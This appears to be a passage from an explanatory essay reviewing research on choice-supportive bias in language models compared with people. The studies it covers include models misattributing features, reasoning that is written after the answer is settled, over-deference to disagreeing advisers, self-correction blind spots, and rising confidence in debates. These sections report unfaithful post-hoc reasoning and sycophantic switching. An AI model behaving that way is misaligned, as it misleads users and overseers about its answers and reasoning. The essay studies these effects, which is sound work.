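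Stocker and Simoncelli suggest that something similar happened with Brehm's appliances. On this view, once Anna decides that Mill Street is the better flat, she stops considering that Park Road might be better, and her opinions of the two move apart. They did not fit the model to any ratings of appliances, so the evidence for it still comes mostly from studies of vision.

Self-perception and self-consistency both hold that a person uses her choice as information. Under self-perception, the choice is one clue to her tastes that she could balance against others, while under self-consistency she treats it as decisive. Self-consistency therefore predicts a bias even when someone has no preference to discover and nothing to regret, as with the dots. That case is hard to explain with dissonance theory, though the theory could still be right about flats and jobs.

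The free-choice results do not distinguish between the three explanations, because all three predict larger shifts after close choices and can explain why a computer's random pick has no effect. Chen and Risen found a clearer effect once students were sure to receive their print, as dissonance theory predicts, but they did not test whether the two studies differed reliably. More than one process may operate in the same person. Self-consistency is the easiest to imagine in a language model, which could treat an earlier answer in its context as settled.

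### When it pays to stick to a choice

This common bias may be useful. Sharot and colleagues suggest that liking what they have chosen helps people commit to it instead of dwelling on what might have been or repeatedly changing their minds. This could help even when the choice was arbitrary, such as a holiday destination picked by sticking a pin in a map. If two options are about equally good, switching back and forth between them can easily leave people worse off than settling for the slightly worse one.

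Stocker and Simoncelli suggest that dropping the alternatives after a decision saves mental effort and gives a person a stable view of the world to act on. Keeping every rejected possibility in mind, with an up-to-date probability for each, takes memory and computation, and the burden grows as one judgement builds on another. Dropping them biases the person's estimate, but the error is smaller when the decision was probably right. Their model predicts that people who know that the dots usually move to the right will choose "right" more often, be correct more often, and misjudge the angle by less.

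So sticking to a choice makes most sense when the decision was well founded, is hard to reverse, and is unlikely to be followed by much new information. Anna is close to this position after signing a year's lease. If she liked Mill Street a little less, she would still have to live there. But if the landlord offered to release her in the first week and the Park Road flat were still available, she would need to compare the two flats accurately, and her first choice would already have widened the gap between her opinions of them.

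## Nineteen models judge the options they chose

In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave language models two tests adapted from research on people. In the memory test, the models had to recall which option each feature had belonged to. In the evaluation test, the models interpreted neutral traits of chosen and rejected options.

### Misplaced features

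The memory test reused the options from Henkel and Mather's experiments. Seventeen models from five families (GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) chose between the options in five pairs. Each option had ten features, such as comfortable seats or an unexplained rattle. Later in the same conversation, the models assigned a list of old and new features to the options. The original lists were still in the context, so a model could in principle get everything right.

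Zhuang and colleagues compared how accurately models matched features to the options they had chosen and to those they had rejected. For example, if a model attributes the rejected car's good seats to the car it chose, its accuracy falls for the rejected car. Most models matched good features more accurately for the options they had chosen.

The model families treated bad features differently. A model that favoured its choice would tend to move bad features to the rejected option, but the GPT models tended to move them to the chosen one. This looks more like a habit of naming the chosen option, whatever the feature, than favouritism. A model that did this equally for good and bad features would show no bias under the scoring used for people. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, had a stronger choice-supportive bias than people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias in the memory test.

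Within a family and generation, larger models were generally less biased. Most models recognised new features as new, and the exceptions were usually small models. This fits the source-monitoring account, because a model that reliably finds a feature in its context doesn't have to guess the feature's source from the choice.

### Neutral traits

Looking things up is less help in the evaluation test, because the context doesn't state how good a neutral trait is. The test has three steps:

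1. A model reads about two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits. It picks one and gives its reasons.
2. A second agent, meaning a model with its own instructions, receives both descriptions and the decision. It interprets the candidates' neutral traits.
3. GPT-4o scores each interpretation from −5 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable).

Suppose a candidate likes to work from written plans. An evaluator could call this thorough or rigid. Zhuang and colleagues ran the test 50 times on each of 19 models and randomly assigned such neutral traits to candidates, so neither side had better ones on average.

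All 19 models interpreted the rejected candidates' neutral traits unfavourably on average. For the chosen candidates, most models' interpretations were roughly neutral or favourable. Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest bias and was close to neutral about the candidates it had chosen. Interpretations were also more favourable for the chosen option in four other scenarios, including healthcare and public policy.

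Zhuang and colleagues also gave the candidate scenario to 284 people, nearly all of whom had a degree or were studying for one. In a separate comparison, they changed "was chosen" in the evaluator's prompt to "was chosen by you".

| Evaluator | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model told that the candidate "was chosen" | 2.30 | −1.6 | 3.9 |
| Model told that the candidate "was chosen by you" | 3.50 | −2.3 | 5.8 |
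| People | 2.11 | −2.17 | 4.28 |

### What the gap measures

Some of the gap may not come from choosing. Both candidates have three good traits, but one set may be more impressive than the other. A model that picks the more impressive candidate may also interpret that person's neutral traits more favorably, and might have done so even before choosing. Chen and Risen found the same problem in the free-choice experiment. The experiment on the nineteen models had no control in which models interpreted the traits before choosing, which would have shown how much of the gap was already there.

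The evaluator may also treat the phrase "was chosen" as evidence. If someone has picked one of two candidates, the chosen candidate is probably the better one, so it is reasonable to interpret an ambiguous trait in that candidate's favour. But the evaluator can see both descriptions, so the decision should add little information. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) also counts against this explanation, since models in that study did not favour a visible answer when the prompt attributed it to another model.

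Adding "by you" partly avoids both problems. It doesn't make the chosen candidate more impressive, and both prompts reveal which candidate won, yet the gap grew by about half. The paper gives the 2.30 a standard error of 2.09, which doesn't fit its report of a highly significant difference. If 2.09 is instead the standard deviation across 50 runs, as seems likely, the increase is about five standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. The increase could still reflect a model following a cue to defend its decision, much as it would follow an instruction to play a role.

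The wording also affects the comparison with people. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that many models are less biased than well-educated people. But the human participants knew they had made the choice themselves, so "was chosen by you" is the fairer match, and with that wording the model's gap was larger than the participants' gap. The participants also faced only one scenario, so the comparison may not hold for healthcare or public policy.

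Using GPT-4o as the scorer is a further weakness. Its task was to judge how far each response supported the chosen option, so it was not blind to the choice and might have scored identical wording differently depending on which candidate it described. It may also have scored a person's brief answer differently from a model's polished one. Being equally generous to everyone would not change the gap, but these biases could. Three of the researchers checked more than 100 responses and agreed that the scores were valid, but they were reviewing scores GPT-4o had already given. The check would have been stronger if they had scored the responses themselves without knowing which candidate had won.

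### Newer models

The models in the original study date from 2024 or earlier. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests on four models, two of them newer, and then tried to remove the bias by retraining (*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*). The memory columns below show accuracy for chosen options minus accuracy for rejected ones.

| Model | Memory gap, good features | Memory gap, bad features | Evaluation, chosen | Evaluation, rejected | Evaluation gap |
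|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.321 | 0.096 | 1.76 | −2.54 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.120 | 0.000 | 2.30 | −3.00 | 5.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.057 | −0.041 | 2.07 | −3.30 | 5.37 |

The memory and evaluation tests gave quite different results. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest memory gap for good features but the largest evaluation gap, so a model can recall features accurately and still evaluate them with bias. It also writes out long reasoning before it answers, but this evidently did not prevent the bias. Larger models were not reliably less biased either. GPT-4o had a smaller memory gap than GPT-4o-mini but a larger evaluation gap. Qwen3-235B had almost no evaluation bias, but it is hard to tell why from one model.

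The memory figures are less reliable. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy for good features was 66% for chosen options and 34% for rejected ones. The average, 50%, is no better than guessing between two options, which is odd for a model with the lists in its context. The figures may instead be the shares of these features that the model assigned to each option.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested more recent models and looked more closely at the effect of "you". They asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then presented each dilemma again with a position the model had not favoured, and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted how often the model then gave the planted position a higher probability than its original answer.

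GPT-4o did this 91% of the time when the prompt described the position as GPT-4o's own earlier answer, but 44% when the prompt attributed it to the user and 17% when it attributed it to another AI. This resembles Henkel and Mather's experiment, in which students accepted false reminders of their choices. In a smaller test that varied the wording, the word "your" had a larger effect than "Note that", although GPT-4o responded strongly only when both were present.

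The effect was much weaker in newer models. When told that the planted position was their own, GPT-5.4 switched to it 12% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 19% and Qwen-3.7-Max 42%. All three still switched more often than when the prompt attributed the position to another AI, but for GPT-5.4 the difference was only five percentage points. The "by you" effect may therefore have shrunk too. That needs a direct test, because Wang and Koch measured which position a model adopts, not how favorably it describes an option.

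A model's ratings also depend on whether it made the work or was only told that it did. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models, up to GPT-5, rate pieces of work, including computer code. Telling a model in the prompt that it had written the code usually changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Ratings rose much more when the work appeared in the conversation as the model's own previous turn, especially if the model had actually produced it. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the effect in Claude Sonnet 4, the only model tested for this.

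Khullar and colleagues also ran a version of the free-choice experiment. Models rated every answer to a multiple-choice question, picked one, and rated them all again. The ratings of the picked answers tended to rise, though less consistently than in the main tests. The researchers also presented the other answers as the model's pick, to check whether naming any answer as the choice would raise its rating. This check addresses anchoring but not Chen and Risen's objection, because noise in the first ratings could still produce the rise.

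### Reasons that follow the answer

In the evaluation test, a model interprets the traits after it has chosen. Reasoning written before the choice should be safer if it determines the choice. But a model may reach an answer early and then generate reasons for it, much as people in the choice-blindness studies explained choices they had not made.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for signs of this in 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. One answer in each pair should be yes and the other no. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a river in India with a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was further south, it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres and said no in 99% of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat was further south,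 it wrongly said no 63% of the time, sometimes arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

To count a pair as unfaithful, Arcuschin and colleagues required accuracy on the two questions to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across similar questions, and the less accurate answers had to follow that lean. The rates varied widely:

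| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

The lowest rates may include some ambiguous questions, since Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs remained ambiguous after filtering. The higher rates may arise because reversing a question causes a model to retrieve different facts, which lead it to a different answer. But retrieval can't explain 18% of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, in which the model changed its argument but not the facts it retrieved. These models were leaning towards the word "yes" or "no" rather than an option they had chosen, so this is not choice-supportive bias. It does show that a model can give a plausible argument for an answer that the argument didn't produce.

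Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked inside five small models for the moment when the answer is settled. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe predicted each model's final yes-or-no answer just before the model began to write its reasoning. On three of the four tasks, with few exceptions, the probe ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the fourth task, logic problems, the figure was 69% to 88%. Written reasoning also generally improved accuracy most on these problems.

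Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the wrong answer while the model was writing. This often changed the answer, and the reasons changed to match. To support its new verdict on a sentence about sport, one model claimed that Lionel Messi was a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

In much larger models, how early the answer can be detected also depends on the question's difficulty. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on fairly easy questions that mostly call for recall and on graduate-level science questions. On the easy ones, probes could often identify the final answer near the start of the reasoning, well before another model reading the text could. Stopping once the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy.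 On the hard questions, the answer emerged more gradually as the model wrote, and stopping early cut up to 30% of the text.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an intermediate result when gpt-oss-20b moved through a simple maze. They interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In 99.87% of the 753 decisions where the model clearly announced a move in its text, the preference had settled before the announcement, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

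The written reasoning still had some influence. When Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's forced move tended to follow the inserted text. In the maze, the choice was still open during the first half of the reasoning, but the second half mostly came after the model had settled on a move. Arguments that appear only in the second half are therefore weak evidence of why it chose that move.

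## Hiding a model's first answer from it

The tests on nineteen models had no control to show how a model would judge the same options without seeing which one it had picked. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London included one in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, a 2025 preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published under a new title in 2026. They asked a model the same question twice, and the second time they either showed or hid its first answer.

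The researchers could record a model's answer and its confidence in that answer, blank out the answer, and ask again, because the model's only record of what it said is the text in its context. No one can run this experiment on people. Anna can say which flat she prefers and how sure she is, but she will remember her answer, and by the time she forgets it she will have forgotten much about the flats as well.

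### Asking twice

The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, and had four steps:

1. Gemma received a question with two possible answers, such as whether the latitude of a place called Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The wrong figure was always 50% above or below the right one, which was hard enough that Gemma got about a quarter of such questions wrong.
2. The researchers recorded its answer and the probability it gave to that answer.
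3. Gemma saw the question again, followed by either its own answer or "xx". The prompt then described another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This adviser agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or had its own answer replaced by "xx" too.
4. Gemma gave a final answer, and the researchers again recorded the probability of the option it had picked first, even if it had now switched.

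The adviser was fictional, and the researchers made up its answers and accuracy to suit each condition. They combined two displays, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy into 36 versions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each.

A model's raw probabilities are often too extreme to serve as confidence. Kumaran and colleagues corrected for this by using 40,000 separate questions to find the rescaling that best matched confidence to the share of right answers. For Gemma, this meant dividing the scores behind the probabilities by 3.3, which turns a raw probability of 99.9% into about 89%.

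In the table of results, "confidence error" is Gemma's final confidence in its first answer minus the confidence it should have had, given its initial confidence and the adviser's accuracy. A positive figure means Gemma was too confident.

| Advice | Switched, answer hidden | Switched, answer shown | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
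| Agrees | close to 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% | | |

The row without advice isolates the effect of seeing the first answer. (Its 12% is calculated from the other figures in the column.) Gemma never switched when its first answer was visible, but it sometimes switched when the answer was hidden, simply because it samples its tokens partly at random and the second prompt was worded differently.

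The rise in confidence is an error. Gemma's first answer came from the same model and the same question, so seeing it again provided no new evidence about where Ban Pa Sak is. Gemma's confidence was 0.21 too high when the answer was shown and almost exactly right when it was hidden. Keeping the answer is not in itself an error, since there was no new reason to change it.

That second result also deals with Chen and Risen's objection to the free-choice experiment. If random noise in the first measurement had caused the change in confidence, the same noise would have appeared when the answer was hidden.

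### How far advice should move an answer

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in its first answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. With only two options, one of them must be wrong. Either Gemma is right and the adviser wrong, or the reverse:

- Gemma right, adviser wrong: 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24
- Gemma wrong, adviser right: 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14

The first case accounts for 0.24 of the total of 0.38, so Gemma's confidence should fall to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. Gemma should still keep its answer.

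When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence changed on average 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. In this example the correct drop is 0.17, so a drop 2.58 times as large would take Gemma's confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37. The other option would then have 0.63, and Gemma would switch to it. The multiplier is an average over many questions and advisers, so it is only a rough guide to any one case.

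Gemma's response to agreement was much closer to correct. If the same adviser agrees, confidence should rise from 0.80 to 0.90. Gemma's average change was 1.10 times the correct one, which would raise its confidence to 0.91.

The over-reaction is also visible in the answers themselves. Between two options, it makes sense to switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than one's own confidence. This holds even if the adviser tends to make the same mistakes, which would alter the 0.63 in the example. It is a real possibility, because the prompt described the adviser as trained on the same data. Kumaran and colleagues estimated the confidence at which Gemma was equally likely to switch or stay:

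| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which switching makes sense | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the most surprising. The prompt stated that 50% was random chance, so the adviser was no better than a coin toss and Gemma should have ignored it. Instead, Gemma usually gave up answers in which it had been up to 77% confident.

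### Stubborn and too easily moved

These two errors are compatible because they have different triggers. Seeing its own answer raises Gemma's confidence, whatever the adviser does. Disagreement from the adviser lowers that confidence too far, whether or not Gemma can see its answer. When both happen at once, the effects partly cancel.

In the example, seeing its first answer adds about 0.21 to Gemma's confidence of 0.80. After separating out that boost, the researchers found that opposing advice still moved Gemma about twice as far as it should, so its confidence falls by 0.34 instead of 0.17. The result is roughly 0.80 + 0.21 − 0.34 = 0.67, close to the correct 0.63. The two large errors mostly cancel, so someone who looked only at the final figure might conclude that Gemma weighs advice sensibly.

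The balance between the errors varies from model to model. The multipliers below come from the tests with the first answer hidden.

| Model | Switched under opposing advice, hidden | Switched under opposing advice, shown | Multiplier, opposing advice | Multiplier, agreeing advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
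| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured | not measured |

In the larger Gemma model, the two errors almost exactly cancelled out, leaving a confidence error of 0.007 when the model could see its answer and the adviser disagreed. In GPT-4o, the over-reaction was larger, and the error was −0.25. GPT-4o can look stubborn or easily swayed, depending on whether it is contradicted. Seeing its answer did little to stop it from switching when an adviser disagreed, but without advice it switched only 0.7% of the time when the answer was visible, compared with 35.2% when it was hidden.

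GPT-4o's confidence figures are harder to interpret than Gemma's. Its confidence was 0.15 too low even when its answer was hidden and it received no advice, so some of the loss came from asking twice. OpenAI does not reveal the probabilities behind o1-preview's answers, so the researchers could study only its switching rate. A fifth model, a small one from DeepSeek, switched more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed. It evidently could not interpret the advice, and the researchers did not analyse the model further.

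Only the stubbornness resembles what people do. People usually move too little towards advice, not too far. Nor is the over-reaction a form of confirmation bias, which would give extra weight to advice that agrees. Gemma gave such advice close to its proper weight when its answer was hidden. (When the answer was visible, its confidence was usually above 0.9 already, which left too little room for a fair test.)

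Sycophancy is a better candidate, because a model that had merely copied how people treat advice should have under-reacted to it. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have taught models to defer too readily. They add that sycophancy alone would not explain their results, since it should also make a model overvalue agreement and cannot account for the boost from a visible answer. They did not compare models with and without this training, so the cause of the over-reaction has not been established.

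### Three other explanations for the stubbornness

A model might stick to a visible answer for reasons unrelated to having chosen it. Kumaran and colleagues tested three such reasons on Gemma.

The simplest possibility is that Gemma copies the letter it sees and ignores the question. A control test used a task Gemma always got right, choosing which of two two-digit numbers was even, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when that answer was correct, so it does read the question again and doesn't copy blindly when it finds the question easy. It could still rely on the displayed letter when it is unsure, as it often is about latitudes.

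Another possible explanation is that models give more weight to text in their context than to facts learned in training. In the main experiment, Gemma's answer was in the context but the geographical facts it had learned were not. The researchers therefore invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma still switched less often when its answer was visible (17.2% of the time) than when it was hidden (33.2%), so the difference in location can't fully explain the bias. It might explain part of it, but the preprint is inconsistent about whether the bias shrank. According to the main text, the bias did not differ significantly from the original experiment, while according to a figure caption it was significantly lower.

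The last possibility is anchoring, in which any visible answer would pull Gemma towards it. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, Gemma switched 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, so the bias had disappeared. The researchers conclude that the bias depends on the answer being the model's own, and they favour the self-consistency explanation, in which a decision once made counts as settled. But the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which might have made that model's answer less persuasive.

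A newer model behaved differently in a related test. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B exam questions with four options and asked for a few sentences of reasoning before each answer. A note then named a wrong option as another participant's answer. On questions the model answered correctly only some of the time, the note alone overturned 27.6% of its correct answers. Putting the model's original reasoning and answer back in the context reduced this effect by 22.3 percentage points. Presenting the same text as another participant's work reduced it by 22.2 points, so the protection hardly depended on who was said to have written the text.

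The two findings can both be true. Gemma saw only an answer letter, which is only as reliable as its source, whereas Qwen saw an argument, which it could follow regardless of who wrote it. Ni also tried attributing an answer without an argument to another participant, which is closer to Gemma's test, but too many of the model's responses exceeded the length limit to draw a conclusion.

Ni also found that this protection makes the model less likely to accept a correction. When Qwen's first answer was wrong, a note naming the right option corrected it 80.2% of the time if the earlier work was absent but only 23.3% if the model could see it. Adding a sound explanation to the note raised the second figure to 71.4%. So a user who suspects that a chatbot is wrong will probably have more success giving a reason than just contradicting it. Unfortunately, a false argument can also make the model more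 likely to abandon a correct answer. When it could see its correct work, it gave up 1.9% of its answers after a wrong note alone and 20.5% when the note included a persuasive false argument.

Telling a model that it wrote a text may, by itself, have little effect on how the model rates it. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) found that 40 model versions rated the same answer only 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself rather than to another model. This fits the modest effects that Wang and Koch found in recent models.

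### Would it happen in an ordinary conversation?

The prompts were artificial. Few users tell a chatbot that an adviser is right exactly 70% of the time, and none replace its earlier replies with "xx". Gemma was also told that it could change its answer, which may have seemed like a hint that it should. But it was told the same thing when it got no advice, and it then switched only about 12% of the time with its answer hidden.

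A more serious problem is that when Gemma's answer was hidden, the adviser's letter was the only answer shown. Some of the 85% may be due simply to that letter being visible. In a normal chat the model's earlier reply stays in view, so the 39.2% is a better guide to everyday behaviour. The hidden condition is best treated as a baseline.

An earlier answer can influence a model's next one even when nothing draws attention to it. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes an experiment that placed a "yes" or "no" in the model's previous turn and then asked a different question. The conversation contained no request for consistency, but the first answer shifted the odds of the second. The shift also appeared in base models, which have had only pretraining.

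The multiple-choice format of the questions also matters. Kumaran and colleagues partly addressed this by fitting a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on general-knowledge questions with four options. The same statistical model then predicted Gemma's confidence and switching fairly well on mathematical word problems. This extends the result from facts to reasoning, although these problems also had listed options.

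Disagreement may affect models even more when they have to write an answer instead of picking one. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 open models that several other models unanimously disagreed with them. The models gave up 22.8% of their correct answers on multiple-choice questions and 71.0% on factual questions without options. The two sets of questions also differed in content, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

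Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview are all much older than current models, but hiding an earlier answer still has a large effect on at least one newer model. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B complete factual statements in its own words. Three scripted participants then all gave the same wrong answer. On statements it had completed correctly, the model went along with them 8% of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 89% when it could not.

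The over-reaction may be fading in some models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that, among 12 models that reasoned before answering, larger ones gave in less often to a unanimous wrong majority. Recent models also differ widely. Ni cites a test by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers and less than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The numbers for Gemma 3 therefore can't be assumed to hold for whichever chatbot Anna uses.

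### Errors that models leave in their own text

If a model trusts its own answers too much, it should be worse at catching its own mistakes than other people's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the model had to continue a reply of its own that began with the wrong answer. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the user's error but ended its own reply without correcting the "3".

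The comparison distinguishes a model that lacks the knowledge to correct an error from one that doesn't check its own answer. A model that corrects an error in the user's message has the knowledge to correct the same error in its own reply. Tsui's measure, the self-correction blind spot, is the proportional drop in the correction rate when the error is in the model's reply instead of the user's message. If a model corrects 60% of errors in the user's message and 21% of the same errors in its own reply, the blind spot is 1 − 0.21/0.60, or 65%.

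That is close to the real average of 64.5% for 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. The errors ranged from trivial slips to faulty steps in mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before they answer, had little or no blind spot.

The average overstates how often this happens in practice, because Tsui planted the errors. When models were given mistakes they had actually made and left uncorrected, presented as the user's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

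Besides ownership, the two versions differ in when the model can check the answer. It starts a new reply after a user's message, but nothing prompts it to stop and check halfway through its own reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate this effect from that of ownership. Gemma's results on even numbers suggest that the new turn matters a lot, since Gemma rejected most of the plainly wrong answers attributed to it once a new message asked for a final answer. Satla and Nagaraj likewise found that 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer in their test, whether it was labeled as the model's own or another model's.

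Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples. In several popular collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains dozens or more. Retraining Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from such a collection reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without retraining, reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%.

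The blind spot is an odd inheritance from people, because a model could learn not to correct itself even if every writer it learned from had carefully corrected their own work. Finished answers leave out the drafts in which writers fixed their mistakes, and annotators prefer answers without visible errors, so a model trained on this material sees very few corrections.

### Growing surer in a debate

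Gemma lost too much confidence when an adviser disagreed. By contrast, models that have to argue a case become more confident as the other side responds. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, staged 60 debates on six policy questions between pairs drawn from ten models. Each side gave an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After every speech, the models privately bet between 0 and 100 on their chance of winning.

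Only one side can win, so the two bets should add up to 100 and average 50. The average bet was 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their own chances at 75% or more by the end.

Some models might have known they were facing a weaker opponent, although that could not justify high bets on both sides. To remove this possibility, Prasad and Nguyen had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable. The average bet still rose from 64.1 to 75.2. When they also told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average bet started at 50.0 and rose to 57.1.

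Part of the overconfidence may come from when the models bet. Each model bet after writing its latest speech but before reading its opponent's, so it had always seen one more speech from its own side. This could inflate every bet, but it doesn't explain well why the bets increased, because the imbalance was one speech in every round and mattered less as the number of speeches grew.

These models had not chosen their positions, so their growing confidence is not choice-supportive bias in the strict sense. But they had to write three speeches in favour of their side, and the speeches were still in the context when they placed their bets. Gemma had only a one-letter answer to defend, and was not told to defend it. That may be why opposition moved the models in different directions, but no experiment has varied only the task.

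People also overestimate their chances in debates. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. The students' estimates varied much more than the models' opening bets, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with about 8. Many students apparently expected to lose, which the models rarely did. Telling models to consider why their opponent might win reduced the rise in their confidence to about three points.

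## Two commitment experiments repeated on models: the essay and the failing investment

The debating models grew more confident about positions assigned to them. Psychologists have studied something similar in people since the 1950s by having them argue against their own views. For example, a student who opposes higher tuition fees writes a short essay in favour of them, and afterwards she opposes them a little less. Dissonance theory predicts this shift mainly when she felt free to refuse, because an order would explain why she wrote something she disagreed with.

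Psychologists call this method induced compliance. In a related experiment on commitment, people choose an investment, learn that it is failing, and decide how much more money to put in. Researchers have run both experiments on language models.

### Does it matter whether people feel free to refuse?

The evidence that free choice matters came largely from small studies. In 1983, Croyle and Cooper had 30 students, in three groups of ten, write about a proposed alcohol ban on campus. Students who argued for the ban after being reminded that they could refuse changed their minds more than students who were simply told to write, by 2.4 standard deviations. Two reviews of similar experiments found average effects of 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations.

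Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues ran a modified version of this experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). In most laboratories, the students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in fees and that a committee wanted arguments in favour. The experimenter told some of them to start writing. Others heard that taking part was completely voluntary, agreed aloud to write, and signed a form. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the committee to look into. Nearly all the laboratories had asked for the students' opinions at least a week earlier.

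| Group | Felt free to decline (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued in favour, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued in favour, instructed | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Students who were free to refuse felt freer than students who followed instructions, but both groups' opinions changed by about the same amount. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.11), far below the averages in the earlier reviews. Writing in favour of the policy did change opinions, by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with writing about something else.

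It is less clear why the essay changed opinions. Students who wrote in favour of the policy felt more conflicted than the third group, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who were free to refuse, the most conflicted ended up the least favourable, which would be unexpected if discomfort had driven the change. Strong opponents may have felt more conflicted and remained opponents. The students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments, which would not require discomfort.

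A possible objection is that the instructed students did not feel forced. On average, they rated their own freedom only slightly below the middle of the scale, so a stricter order might have made a difference. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, looks for evidence outside the laboratory, in studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing, where the commitments are much larger. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) answer their critics by pointing to the older literature's small samples and lack of open data.

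The replication casts doubt on the textbook claim that people must feel free to refuse for writing an essay to change their minds. It doesn't overturn the finding that choosing between options changes how much people like them, because its students chose whether to do a task rather than which of two things to have.

### GPT-4o writes about Vladimir Putin

A year later, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an experiment in which a language model did respond to free choice. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution, a topic in statistics. They then told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should not base its answers on the essay, and asked it to rate Putin's leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic record and his vision.

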